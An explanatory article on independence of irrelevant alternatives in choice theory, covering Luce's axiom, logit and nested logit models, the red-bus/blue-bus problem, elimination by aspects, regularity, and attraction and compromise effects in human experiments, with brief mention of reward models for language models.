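# Independence of irrelevant alternatives and decoy effects in language model choices

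## Luce's choice axiom and the logit model

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is the condition that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever other options are available. Economists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers use records of choices to estimate utilities, numbers that express how strongly a chooser favours each option. The logit models they mostly use for this assume IIA. People often violate the condition, and so do language models, whose utilities researchers now estimate in the same way.

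Suppose a café offers a customer coffee or tea every morning, and she takes coffee 60 times in 100. The odds of coffee over tea are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The café then adds milk to the menu, and on some mornings she has milk instead of coffee or tea. (In choice theory, a "menu" or "choice set" is the set of options on offer in one choice.) IIA requires coffee and tea to lose in proportion to the shares they had, so that the odds stay at 1.5. If milk mostly replaced tea, the odds of coffee over tea would rise, which would violate IIA.

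### From constant odds to fixed strengths

The American psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the condition as an axiom in his 1959 monograph *Individual Choice Behavior*. Under Luce's choice axiom, the probability of choosing option i from a smaller menu S is i's probability on the full menu divided by the sum of the full-menu probabilities of all options in S. Removing options therefore only rescales the probabilities of those that remain. Dividing the formula for i by the formula for j cancels the sum, so the ratio of the two probabilities is the same on every menu that contains both, which is the IIA property.

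Constant ratios are enough to give each option a number. Write P(i, S) for the probability of choosing i from menu S, and assume that no probability is exactly zero or one. Pick any option r as a yardstick and give it strength v(r) = 1. Give every other option i the strength v(i) = P(i, {i, r}) / P(r, {i, r}), which is its odds against r in a straight choice between the two. On any menu S that contains r, IIA makes P(i, S) equal to v(i) times P(r, S). The probabilities on S add up to 1, so P(r, S) must be 1 divided by the sum of the strengths, and therefore

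P(i, S) = v(i) / (sum of v(j) over all j in S).

If r is not in S, we can add it, apply the formula, and then remove it. Removing r leaves the ratios among the other options' choice probabilities unchanged, and these ratios determine the probabilities because they must sum to 1. Yellott (1977) notes in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* that the choice probabilities determine the strengths only up to multiplication by a constant.

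If coffee has strength 3, tea 2 and milk 1, then on a menu of coffee and tea, the probability of choosing coffee is 3/5, or 60%, and the probability of choosing tea is 40%. Adding milk raises the total strength to 6, so the probabilities become 50% for coffee, 33.3% for tea and 16.7% for milk. Coffee loses 10 percentage points and tea loses 6.7, the same 3 to 2 ratio as their original probabilities.

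The rule also requires odds to multiply across pairs. If coffee is chosen over tea at odds of 1.5 to 1 and tea over milk at 2 to 1, coffee must be chosen over milk at 3 to 1, or 75% of the time.

### Utilities, noise and scale

Luce's axiom restricts observable probabilities and involves no account of what goes on in the chooser. Random utility models add one. Each option has a fixed utility u(i) and a random part that the chooser draws afresh at every choice, and she takes the option with the highest total. To get probabilities out of this, one has to pick a distribution for the random part. The usual pick is the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with its longer tail on the high side, also known as the double exponential or extreme value distribution. If the random parts are independent of each other and all follow the same Gumbel curve, the result is the multinomial logit model:

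P(i, S) = exp(μ u(i)) / (sum of exp(μ u(j)) over all j in S).

With μ = 1 and u(i) = log v(i), this is Luce's rule. The drinks have utilities of 1.10, 0.69 and 0. The first two differ by 0.405, which is the natural logarithm of the odds, 1.5. This logarithm is called the log-odds, and its unit is the nat.

The scale factor μ converts utility differences into log-odds, and a larger μ means less noise. TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, a chapter for transport modellers, gives the variance of the noise as π²/(6μ²), so doubling μ halves the noise's typical size. With the drinks' utilities held fixed, a scale of 2 would raise coffee's share against tea from 60% to 69%, and a scale of 0.5 would lower it to 55%. Analysts can estimate only the product of μ and u from choices, so they have to fix the scale by convention, and the Transport and Mobility Laboratory's lecture slides *Multinomial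 logit* suggest setting it to 1. If the fitted utility gap is twice as large in one chooser as in another, the difference may therefore reflect a stronger preference or less noisy choices, and the fitted utilities alone don't show which. The utilities also have no meaningful zero, since adding the same constant to all of them changes no probability.

The formula turns up under several names. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, point out that every logistic regression on discrete choices implicitly assumes it, and that neuroscientists and cognitive psychologists know it as the softmax function (which is also how a language model turns its scores for possible next tokens into probabilities). On a menu of two it becomes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing i over j is

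v(i) / (v(i) + v(j)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(i) − u(j)))), with μ = 1.

Chess players' Elo ratings are based on this model. According to *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025), so is the standard way of training a language model on human preferences. Raters compare two answers to a prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the difference between the two scores predicts which answer the rater picks.

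### Gumbel noise against normal noise

L. L. Thurstone proposed the random utility idea in 1927, before Luce's axiom, for judgments such as which of two tones is louder. He used normally distributed noise instead of Gumbel noise, but considered the normal curve provisional and suggested that others might try different shapes. For pairs, the Thurstonian model and Luce's rule are hard to tell apart. If the customer chooses coffee over tea 60% of the time and tea over milk two-thirds of the time, the Thurstonian model predicts that she will choose coffee over milk 75.3% of the time, while Luce's rule predicts 75%.

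On three options the two models separate a little further. The table carries the same fit over to the full menu.

| Menu and model | Coffee | Tea | Milk | Odds of coffee over tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee and tea, either model | 60% | 40% | – | 1.50 |
| All three, Luce's rule | 50.0% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 1.50 |
| All three, normal noise | 51.7% | 33.7% | 14.6% | 1.53 |

So normal noise breaks IIA, but here by only 0.02 nats, which would take a great many choices to detect. Departures can be much larger if the random parts of some options are correlated. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called IIA "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed a workable way to estimate a model with correlated noise.

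Work by Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley had already shown that the Gumbel distribution yields Luce's rule, and the proof is short. Suppose each option i has an independent waiting time Y(i), exponentially distributed with rate 1. Then −log Y(i) has a Gumbel distribution, and choosing the option with the highest u(i) − log Y(i) is the same as choosing the one with the lowest Y(i)/v(i), where v(i) = exp(u(i)). Each Y(i)/v(i) is an exponential waiting time with rate v(i), so the probability that option i has the lowest is v(i) divided by the sum of the rates for all options, which is Luce's rule.

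Yellott asked whether noise distributions other than the Gumbel also lead to Luce's axiom, keeping Thurstone's assumption that the random parts are independent and share one distribution. For choices between two options, some do. These choices depend only on the difference between two random parts, which has to follow a logistic curve, and the Gumbel is not the only distribution whose differences are logistic. Yellott thought the known example was too contrived for anyone to want to build a theory of choice on it. When the data cover three options, with the menu of all three as well as the pairs, the model is equivalent to Luce's axiom if and only if the noise is Gumbel. Yellott also conjectured that menus of three would identify any other noise distribution in the same way. He found a counterexample in a later note, but the theorem about Luce's axiom does not depend on that conjecture.

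A Bradley–Terry model's good fit to pairwise choices is almost no evidence that IIA holds on larger menus, because models that disagree about larger menus can fit the same pairs. Yellott's example is a threshold model that Dawkins published in 1969 with a good deal of pairwise data. Dawkins's model, Luce's rule and Thurstone's model all fitted the data very well. But on a menu of three, Dawkins's model predicts that the worst option's share does not depend on how good the middle option is. No model of Thurstone's type can reproduce this prediction, and Yellott thought it too strong to be true in general.

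Yellott's other main result gives a reason to use Gumbel noise. Suppose the menu of coffee, tea and milk is replaced with k identical cups of each, and the customer still takes one. It seems reasonable that her chance of choosing coffee should not depend on k. Among models of Thurstone's type, only Gumbel noise guarantees this. The highest of k Gumbel draws has the same distribution as a single draw, shifted up by an amount that is equal for every drink, so the shift does not affect her choice. With normal noise, the highest of k draws varies less and less as k grows, so the probability that she takes her favourite approaches 1. The result requires every drink to have the same number of copies. In Gerard Debreu's 1960 counterexample to Luce's axiom, only one option gains a near-duplicate.

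Gumbel noise also causes a problem when a questionnaire asks for the worst option. If the customer names the drink with the lowest total, her answers violate IIA even though her choices of the best drink satisfy it. With strengths of 3 for coffee, 2 for tea and 1 for milk, the odds that she names tea rather than coffee as the worst are 1.5 when those are the only two drinks and about 1.78 when milk is added. Luce proved in 1959 that no model of this family can satisfy his axiom for both best and worst choices unless all options are equally likely. Yellott shows that one can avoid the problem by reversing the sign of the fixed utilities for the "worst" question and leaving the noise unchanged. Whether a chooser actually answers this way has to be tested.

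### Regularity

Regularity, a weaker condition than IIA, requires that adding an option never raise the probability of choosing an option already on the menu. Caliari and Petri (2025), in *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload*, write it as p(x, A) ≥ p(x, B) whenever menu B contains everything on menu A. Luce's rule satisfies regularity because a new option adds a positive number to the denominator and leaves the numerator unchanged. A choice rule can satisfy regularity and still violate IIA. If adding milk to a menu of coffee and tea left coffee at 60% and cut tea from 40% to 20%, regularity would hold because neither original drink gained, but IIA would fail because the odds of coffee over tea would double from 1.5 to 3.

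Every random utility model satisfies regularity, provided that the utilities and the noise do not depend on the menu. If coffee has the highest total of utility and noise among three drinks, it also has the highest total in any pair that includes it. A failure of regularity is therefore more serious than a failure of IIA. If adding an option changes the odds between the others but raises none of their shares, a better noise distribution may explain the result. If adding an option raises another's share, no noise distribution can explain it, and the analyst has to suppose that the utilities, or the set of options the chooser considers, change with the menu.

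Caliari and Petri study a chooser who first draws up a shortlist and then applies a logit rule to it. Suppose x has strength 1 and y has strength 9. When only x and y are available, she shortlists both and picks x 10% of the time. If adding z, which also has strength 1, leads her to shortlist x and z instead, she picks x half the time. This violates regularity, which requires that adding an option never raises the share of an existing one. Caliari and Petri prove that the shares satisfy regularity for every possible assignment of strengths only if the shortlist comes from maximising a utility. Choices can therefore depart from Luce's model even when the last step uses a logit formula.

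### Predicting choices on new menus

Analysts tolerate IIA because it reduces the data they need. Ten options make 1,013 different menus of two or more, and without some restriction, an analyst must observe every menu to learn all the choice probabilities. Under IIA, the analyst needs only nine utilities, with the tenth fixed at zero, and can estimate them from any collection of menus that links all the options. For example, if customers choose coffee over tea 60% of the time and tea over milk two-thirds of the time, IIA implies that coffee, tea and milk will have shares of 50%, 33% and 17% when all three are offered.

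The prediction is easy to check by offering her all three options repeatedly and counting how often she picks each. If the shares differ from the prediction, the utilities estimated from the pairs describe only her choices between pairs, and an analyst who had started with the larger menu would have estimated different utilities for the same person.

### Two other conditions with the same name

Kenneth Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, from his work on voting around 1950, applies to rules that turn many people's rankings into one collective decision. It requires that the collective choice between a and b depend only on how each voter ranks a against b. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example in which three voters prefer blue to red and two prefer red to blue. Blue wins under the Borda count, which gives an option one point for each option a voter ranks below it. Then they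 add green, which red's two supporters rank second and the other three voters rank last. Red now wins with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2, although no voter has changed how they rank red against blue.

Each voter in the example is consistent, so the failure comes from aggregating their preferences. A single procedure can satisfy Luce's condition and still violate Arrow's. A Bradley–Terry reward model satisfies Luce's IIA because it gives each answer one fixed score. But Maura-Rivero and colleagues draw on an earlier theorem that fitting such a model to raters who disagree amounts to a Borda count, and they conclude that adding a new answer and refitting the scores can reverse the order of two old ones.

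The other condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives is a contraction condition on deterministic choice, which economists know as Amartya Sen's property alpha. If a chooser picks x from a menu, she must also pick x from any smaller menu drawn from it that still contains x. A diner violates this condition if she orders apple pie when the options are apple and blueberry but switches to blueberry when cherry is also available. Sen doubted that all such switches are irrational. A polite guest may decline the last apple in a basket but take that same apple if there is a second one, because the second apple changes what taking the first one means.

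According to Caliari and Petri, theorists usually treat alpha, which some also call IIA, as the deterministic counterpart of regularity. Alpha is much weaker than Luce's axiom. The customer whose shares went from 60 and 40 to 60, 20 and 20 still chooses coffee most often on both menus, so her favourite drink does not violate alpha. However, a logit model fitted to her first menu would get the odds on the second wrong by a factor of two.

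## The red-bus/blue-bus problem and nested logit

Gerard Debreu, a mathematical economist, published his counterexample to Luce's axiom in a 1960 review of Luce's book. A listener chooses a recording to hear from a set of two or three. The possible recordings are a Debussy quartet and two versions of Beethoven's eighth symphony by the same orchestra under different conductors. In the passage as quoted by Kruis, Maris and colleagues (2019) in *The physics of (ir)rational choice*, the listener chooses the Debussy with probability 3/5 when the only alternative is one of the Beethovens, and he chooses each Beethoven with probability 1/2 when only those two are on offer.

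Under Luce's axiom, the strengths have to be 3 for the Debussy and 2 for each Beethoven, so he picks the Debussy from all three with probability 3/7, or about 43%. Adding the second Beethoven therefore makes him more likely to choose Beethoven than Debussy, although he doesn't care who conducts. One would expect him to keep choosing the Debussy 3/5 of the time and to split the remaining 2/5 evenly between the two Beethovens. Debreu offered this as a thought experiment, but Kruis and colleagues report that similar experiments have since supported the intuition.

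### A second coat of paint

Economists usually tell the story with buses and associate this version with Daniel McFadden, who developed logit models for forecasting travel. In Bierlaire's EPFL lecture slides, *Nested logit models*, a commuter can go by car or by blue bus. Both take equally long, and she chooses each half the time. The bus company then adds a red bus that is identical except for its colour. Logit gives all three options the same utility and so predicts a share of 1/3 for each, though one would expect 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus.

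Under the expected answer, the odds of the car over the blue bus double from 1 to 2, a shift of 0.69 nats in the log odds. Replacing Gumbel noise with independent normal noise shifted the log odds in the café example by 0.02 nats, so this violation of IIA is much larger.

The prediction gets worse as more clones, or duplicates of an existing option, are added. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) compares a train with a utility of 1 to any number of identical buses with a utility of 0.9. At a scale of 1, logit predicts that the train's share of choices is 52% against one bus, 10% against ten and 1% against a hundred.

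The example depends on the red bus adding nothing except its colour. Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, points out that logit's answer would be reasonable if a second bus shortened the wait or freed up seats, because some drivers would then have a reason to switch. Whether IIA fails therefore depends on how choosers see the options, which the analyst cannot determine from the formula.

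The problem also arises when an option is removed. *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice* (Yang and Brandenburger, 2026) builds on Luce's observation that IIA is the rule for conditional probabilities. Under this rule, the shares on a smaller menu are calculated by taking the choices from the larger menu and discarding those that went to the missing option. Suppose the true shares are 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus, and the company withdraws the red bus. Discarding the red-bus mornings gives the car 1/2 out of 3/4, or two-thirds. But the commuter wanted a bus on those mornings and will now take the blue one, so the car's share stays at a half.

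### Why independent noise fails

Changing the noise distribution does not solve the problem. If the car and the two buses have equal fixed utilities, and their random parts are independent draws from the same distribution, then by symmetry each is chosen a third of the time, whether the noise is Gumbel, normal or anything else.

The problem comes from logit's assumption that the random parts of the options' utilities are independent. The random part covers everything that affects the choice and that the analyst has not measured. For a bus, this might include rain at the stop or whether the commuter minds standing. Nearly all of it applies to both buses, so a commuter who is put off the blue bus one morning is put off the red one too. Logit instead gives the red bus a separate random draw, which lets it beat the car on mornings when the blue bus does not. If both buses shared a single draw,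 the red bus could beat the car only when the blue bus did too, and the car would keep its half share.

Independent noise causes the problem only if every option also has the same amount of noise. If the car's random part varied enormously and the buses' hardly at all, the car would beat both buses on about half the mornings and lose to both on the rest, even with independent draws. *Random Utility*, a survey chapter on discrete choice, describes "heteroscedastic" models, which relax the equal-noise assumption but keep independence. These models can handle one option that differs from the rest, but not two buses and two trains, because the trains would need to be much noisier than the buses for one menu and much less noisy for another.

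McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, uses a pony and two bicycles to rule out a wider class of models, in which each option has one number for its appeal and choice probabilities depend only on the differences between these numbers. People choose the pony over either bicycle half the time and treat the bicycles as equivalent, so half choose the pony and a quarter choose each bicycle from the full menu. In these models, the pony's number must be higher than a bicycle's, since more people choose the pony from the full menu. A bicycle should therefore be chosen less often against the pony than against the other bicycle, but it is chosen exactly half the time in both pairs. McFadden concludes that a useful extension of Luce's model must account for how similar the options are, which a single utility for each option doesn't capture.

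### Nested logit

Nested logit keeps Gumbel noise but lets similar options share part of it. The analyst assigns each option to exactly one group, called a nest. If the two buses are in the same nest, the random part of each bus's utility has two pieces, one shared by both buses and one of its own. A parameter λ, with 0 < λ ≤ 1, gives the size of the bus's own piece relative to the whole. According to *EPFL's Nested logit models*, which expresses λ as a ratio of scales, the utilities of two options in the same nest have a correlation of 1 − λ². Options in different nests have a correlation of zero.

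The choice probabilities follow in three steps, with the overall scale fixed at 1. Start inside a nest B. The common piece is the same for every option there, so it cannot affect which of them wins. What remains is an ordinary logit choice with noise λ times the usual size, which amounts to dividing the utilities by λ:

P(i | B) = exp(u(i)/λ) / (sum of exp(u(j)/λ) over all j in B).

The next step is to work out how good the best option in the nest is. The highest of several Gumbel draws is again a Gumbel draw of the same size, shifted upwards, even if the draws start from different fixed utilities. Leaving the common piece aside, the best total in nest B is therefore a Gumbel draw of size λ plus a fixed amount λI(B), where

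I(B) = log(sum of exp(u(j)/λ) over all j in B).

The course slides *Generalized Extreme Value Models* call I(B) the inclusive value. It rises with the quality and number of the options in the nest.

Finally, add the common piece back. The model gives it the distribution that brings the nest's noise up to a full-sized Gumbel draw, and one exists for every λ between 0 and 1. The nests then compete like single options in an ordinary logit model:

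P(B) = exp(λI(B)) / (sum of exp(λI(C)) over all nests C).

The probability of choosing option i is P(i | B) times P(B). If λ is 1 for every nest, this product simplifies to the plain logit formula.

Put the car in a nest by itself and the two buses together, and give all three a utility of 0. For a nest with a single option, λI is just that option's utility, which is 0 for the car. The bus nest has an inclusive value of log 2, so

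P(car) = 1 / (1 + exp(λ log 2)) = 1 / (1 + 2^λ).

With n bus colours, the 2 becomes n.

| λ | Correlation between buses | Car, two colours | Each bus, two colours | Car, ten colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 9.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 41.4% | 29.3% | 24.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 48.3% | 25.9% | 44.3% |
| approaching 0 | approaching 1 | 50% | 25% | 50% |

Even a correlation of 0.75 recovers only about half of the share the car loses under logit when the second colour arrives, and ten colours still cut the car's share to less than half of what it was. Nested logit slows the loss, but with any λ above zero, enough clones will still drive the car's share toward zero. The loss stops only in the limit as λ approaches zero.

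Nested logit accommodates Debreu's listener a little more easily. The Debussy is 1.5 times as strong as one Beethoven, so its share when both Beethovens are available is 1.5/(1.5 + 2^λ). This share rises from Debreu's 3/7 at λ = 1 to the expected 3/5 as λ approaches 0. When λ is below about 0.58, the Debussy gets more than half the choices even from the full menu, so adding the second Beethoven no longer switches the listener's preference from Debussy to Beethoven.

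### Estimating λ

Bierlaire's *Nested logit* says that the analyst must estimate λ from the data. *Logit models relaxing the iid hypothesis*, a guide to software for these models, describes two ways to do it. The first is to fit the choices within nests, use the result to compute the inclusive values, and then fit the choices between nests. This gives consistent estimates but wastes information. The second is to fit everything at once, which is more efficient, but EPFL warns that the likelihood can have several peaks, so the software may stop at the wrong one.

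Pairwise choices contain little information about λ, because it affects them only by making choices within a nest less noisy than choices across nests. Suppose commuters choose the blue bus over the car at odds of 1.5 to 1 and are indifferent between the car and the red bus. Under Luce's rule, the odds of blue over red are also 1.5 to 1. Nested logit with λ = 0.5 doubles the log-odds, which gives odds of 2.25 to 1. An analyst with plenty of data could detect the difference. But if the two buses are equally good, as in the textbook story, all three pairs split evenly whatever λ is, and no amount of pairwise data can show that adding a second bus will leave the car's share unchanged.

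### Where IIA still holds, and what wrong nests do

IIA still holds within a nest. The odds of choosing the blue bus over the red one do not depend on the car or on a third bus colour, as *Logit models relaxing the iid hypothesis* notes. The odds between options in different nests can change, but only with the contents of those two nests. A bicycle in its own nest therefore takes the same proportion of travellers from the car as from the buses, because its term appears only in the denominator that all options share. If most of the new cyclists used to take the bus, this prediction will be wrong in the same way as plain logit's.

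A nested logit with the wrong nests can predict worse than plain logit. Suppose an analyst groups the car with the blue bus and leaves the red bus alone. With λ = 0.5, the model gives the red bus 41.4% and the car 29.3%. The car's true share is 50%, and plain logit gave it 33.3%. The analyst could detect the mistake by estimating λ from choices on the full menu, but not by taking λ from an earlier study. If utilities are held equal and λ is fitted to the true shares, the red bus's 25% requires 2^λ = 3, so λ is about 1.58, which is outside the permitted range.

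Physical resemblance does not always show which options belong in the same nest. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, define two options as duplicates if replacing one with the other does not change the probability of choosing any of the remaining options. By this test, whether two options are duplicates depends on the chooser. If a commuter cares about colour and not about the type of vehicle, a red car and a red bus may be closer substitutes for her than a red bus and a blue bus.

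They also give an example in which no set of separate nests is adequate. Airline r flies to two destinations, s flies only to the first and t only to the second. A traveller likes both destinations equally and doesn't care which airline she flies. She picks r three-quarters of the time against either rival, because r gets every trip to the destination the rival doesn't serve and half the trips to the other. When all three are available, r gets half the trips to each destination, so its share is 1/2, where Luce's rule would predict 3/5. Separate nests are inadequate because r shares a destination with each rival, but s and t don't share one with each other. The usual remedy is a cross-nested logit, which lets an option belong to several nests.

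The nests in a nested logit model describe correlation between options and don't imply that people decide in any particular order. Because a diagram of nests looks like a decision tree, readers sometimes think the commuter first decides to go by bus and then picks a colour. *Advanced Choice Models*, a set of lecture slides from the Hawkins Tech Lab, warns against this reading.

### Elimination by aspects

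Amos Tversky's 1972 theory of elimination by aspects does describe choice as a sequence of steps. It treats each option as a set of weighted aspects. The chooser picks one aspect at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and drops every option that lacks it. She repeats this with the remaining options until only one is left. Aspects that all the remaining options share don't affect the choice, since they cannot eliminate anything.

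Suppose the car has a single aspect of weight 1, both buses share a "bus" aspect of weight 0.9, and each bus has its own colour aspect of weight 0.1. When the choice is between the car and the blue bus, each has a total weight of 1, so they split evenly. Between the two buses only the colours count, and they split evenly too. With all three options, the weights add up to 2.1, and the commuter takes the car if its aspect comes up first, which happens 1/2.1 or 47.6% of the time. Each bus gets 26.2%. The two buses usually survive or drop out together, and the red bus takes most of its share from the blue one. A new option tends to draw mainly from the options most like it, which Tversky called the similarity effect.

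Nested logit with a λ of about 0.14 gives exactly the same shares on all four menus, so the red-bus example cannot distinguish between the two theories. Kruis and colleagues reproduce Debreu's expected 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 with another mechanism. In their model, borrowed from the physics of magnets, the two Beethoven recordings suppress each other, and the listener stops as soon as only one recording is still active. They acknowledge that one could object to choosing the model's settings to produce the desired probabilities, but they reply that settings which agree on one menu make different, testable predictions about further choices. That seems right, but it also means that a similarity effect is weak evidence for any particular mechanism.

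Elimination by aspects handles a related case that Luce's rule cannot. Suppose the blue bus offers a free biscuit and passengers do not care about colour. The blue bus then has everything the red bus has plus the biscuit, so passengers always choose it over the red bus, however little they value the biscuit. The biscuit hardly affects their choice between the blue bus and the car. Under Luce's rule, a blue bus strong enough to be chosen over the red bus almost every time would also be chosen over the car almost every time. Nested logit can approximate the pattern with a λ close to 0, because tiny differences in utility then decide choices inside the nest.

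Gul and colleagues propose a shorter, two-step procedure called the attribute rule. The chooser first picks an attribute and then picks an option that has it, using a separate Luce-type formula for each step. If "bus" has a value of 3 and "train" a value of 2, she chooses the bus 60% of the time when there is one bus and one train. If there are three buses of different colours, she takes the train 40% of the time and each bus 20%. The train's share stays at 40% however many colours the company adds, a result that nested logit gives only in the limit.

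### Probit and mixed logit

Both of these models relax IIA without requiring separate nests. Multinomial probit uses normal noise and lets the random parts of any two options be correlated, as in the model that Wise and Hausman made workable. If the buses have a correlation of 0.75, probit gives the car 42.0% on the full menu, compared with 41.4% from nested logit at the same correlation. The car's share here therefore depends almost entirely on the correlation and very little on the shape of the noise. Probit is hard to compute because its probabilities have no simple formula for menus of three or more options, and in 1976 McFadden considered it impractical for standard algorithms with more than four. Analysts now usually approximate the probabilities by simulation.

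Mixed logit averages the logit formula over a distribution of tastes. Suppose half of a group would choose a pony over a bicycle at odds of 50 to 1, and the other half would choose the bicycle at the same odds. The pony's share against one bicycle is 50%. With a second bicycle, the pony's share falls to 96.2% in the first half and 1.0% in the second, for an average of 48.6%. Each person obeys IIA, but the group's odds of choosing the pony over the first bicycle rise from 1 to about 1.9.

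Pooled choices can violate IIA solely because the choosers differ from one another, or because a single chooser's tastes shift from one occasion to the next. McFadden observes that a single subject who draws a new utility function for every choice is formally equivalent to a population of people with fixed but different utilities.

### Why random utility models cannot break regularity

Nested logit, probit and mixed logit are all random utility models. Each is equivalent to drawing a random ranking of all the options for each choice and picking the highest-ranked one on the menu. (Exact ties have probability zero.) These models therefore satisfy regularity, which means that adding options to a menu cannot increase the share of an option x already on it. This holds because any ranking that puts x first on the larger menu also puts x first on the smaller one.

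For three options, the proof also gives the exact size of the loss. The car wins against the blue bus in every ranking that puts the car above it. In some of these rankings the car is above the red bus as well, and in the rest the red bus comes first. Hence

P(car, {car, blue}) = P(car, {car, blue, red}) + Pr(red above car above blue).

Logit with equal utilities gives each of the six rankings of the car and the two buses a probability of 1/6. Adding the second bus therefore lowers the probability of choosing the car from 1/2 to 1/3, because the car loses the travelers who rank the new bus first, the car second and the old bus last. In the expected answer, the car stays at 1/2 and this ranking has a probability of zero, since nobody places the car between two buses that she regards as the same. Nested logit with λ = 0.5 gives the ranking a probability of 0.086. The remedies make substitution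 more realistic by making it less likely that a ranking separates similar options.

Elimination by aspects is also a lottery over rankings, even though it involves no utilities. The chooser could draw a random order of all the aspects before seeing the menu, then work down it, skipping any aspect that cannot eliminate an option. This would give the same choice probabilities, and each order of aspects puts the options in a fixed ranking. Gul and colleagues prove that their attribute rule is a lottery over rankings too, and that attribute rules can approximate any random utility model.

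So no random utility model can produce an attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option raises the share of the one it resembles. The model that Kruis and colleagues take from the physics of magnets can produce one, so it is not a random utility model. For a lottery over rankings to produce one, the last term in the equation would have to be negative, but that term is a probability. The nested logit formulas can make it negative if the analyst lets λ go above 1. If λ = 3 and the car and the blue bus start at 50% each, adding a poor red bus that attracts only 5% of the choices raises the blue bus to 52%. But at that value of λ the formulas no longer describe someone who picks the highest of several noisy utilities, so the fitted numbers can no longer be interpreted as utilities.

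Allowing negative probabilities outright explains even less. Yang and Brandenburger note that, for a finite set of options with data on every menu, a mixture of deterministic choice rules can reproduce any pattern of choice if some of the weights may be negative.

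## Attraction and compromise effects in human choice

Luce wrote in 1977 that regularity was the one general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had contradicted. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, reported an experiment that contradicted it. They asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, photographic films and television sets, and gave two attributes for each option. In one choice, a six-pack of beer cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, while another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70.

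The researchers then added a third beer that cost $1.80 and had a rating of 40. The first beer dominates the third, meaning it is at least as good on both attributes and better on one. The second beer doesn't, because it costs more. The added beer is called the decoy, the beer that dominates it is the target, and the remaining beer is the competitor. Hardly anyone should choose the decoy, and in the experiment it received about 2% of choices.

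Across all six products, the target's share averaged 9.2 percentage points higher with a decoy than without one, and it rose in 18 of 24 comparisons. The size of the gain depended on the decoy's position.

| Decoy beer | How it compares with the target | Average gain for the target, all products |
|---|---|---|
| $1.80, rated 40 | Same price, lower quality | 13 points |
| $1.80, rated 30 | Same price, much lower quality | 13 points |
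| $2.20, rated 40 | Worse on both | 8 points |
| $2.20, rated 50 | Same quality, higher price | 4 points |

The 4-point gain was not statistically significant. The effect was also weaker when the researchers followed individual students. Ninety-three of them chose again two weeks later with the decoys removed. The target's share was 56% with the decoy and 53% without it, a shift of about 0.2 nats in the log-odds of target over competitor. Huber and colleagues attributed the weaker effect to students repeating their earlier answers, which seems plausible.

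They also suggest that nobody had noticed the effect before because the option added in earlier experiments was good enough to take a substantial share of choices from the others. This loss could hide any help it gave to one of them.

### Simonson's beers and compromises

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, ran a version with a decoy for each option. He gave each of 372 students one of three questionnaires, so they saw only one of the beer menus below.

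| Menu | $1.90 beer, rated 65 | $2.80 beer, rated 75 | Decoy | Odds of cheaper over dearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pair | 31% | 69% | – | 0.45 |
| Pair plus a $2.20 beer, rated 65 | 43% | 55% | 2% | 0.78 |
| Pair plus a $3.10 beer, rated 75 | 19% | 77% | 4% | 0.25 |

Each decoy shifts the log-odds by 0.55 to 0.60 nats towards the beer that dominates it. For comparison, adding the red bus in the textbook example shifts the log-odds by 0.69 nats.

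Simonson was mainly interested in the compromise effect, in which an option is chosen more often because a new, more extreme option makes it the middle one. The effect does not require any option to be inferior to another. He offered a $350 television with a picture rating of 85 and a $299 one with a rating of 80, and added a third set that was either more expensive or cheaper than both. When the third set cost $503, the $350 set was in the middle and received 51% of choices, compared with 43% when it was not. When the third set cost $146, the $299 set was in the middle and received 48%, compared with 23% when it was not.

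He also ordered five calculators from 8 functions and a 1% chance of needing repair to 40 functions and a 9% chance, and asked students to choose among three adjacent ones. Students chose the 16-function calculator 26% of the time when it was at one end of the three and 48% of the time when it was in the middle. Across 11 options in five product categories, an option's share of choices was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle, and the difference was significant for nine of the 11.

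A new option normally takes some share for itself, which makes it hard to measure how much it increases the appeal of an adjacent option. Simonson avoided this problem by describing some options as unavailable. Students split evenly between an apartment 11 miles away in very good condition and one 6 miles away in fair condition. When the questionnaire also described an unavailable apartment 1 mile away in worse condition, 66% chose the one at 6 miles. The students could choose from the same two apartments in both cases, so any model with fixed utilities predicts no change.

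### Which effects break regularity

The next table uses invented shares. Each example starts with an even split between A and B, then adds a third option, X. The shift is the change in the log-odds of B over A.

| What happens when X is added | A | B | X | Shift towards B | IIA | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luce's rule | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0 | Holds | Holds |
| Similarity effect, X resembles B | 48% | 32% | 20% | −0.41 | Fails | Holds |
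| Compromise effect, B gains only relative to A | 30% | 48% | 22% | +0.47 | Fails | Holds |
| Compromise effect, B gains share | 25% | 55% | 20% | +0.79 | Fails | Fails |
| Attraction effect, B dominates X | 42% | 56% | 2% | +0.29 | Fails | Fails |

The attraction effect in the last row moves the odds less than the compromise effect in the third row, but only the attraction effect violates regularity. An effect violates regularity if it raises B's share above the 50% it had in the pair, which is easy when almost nobody picks the decoy. A compromise effect may or may not do this, because the extreme option is often attractive enough to take a sizable share itself.

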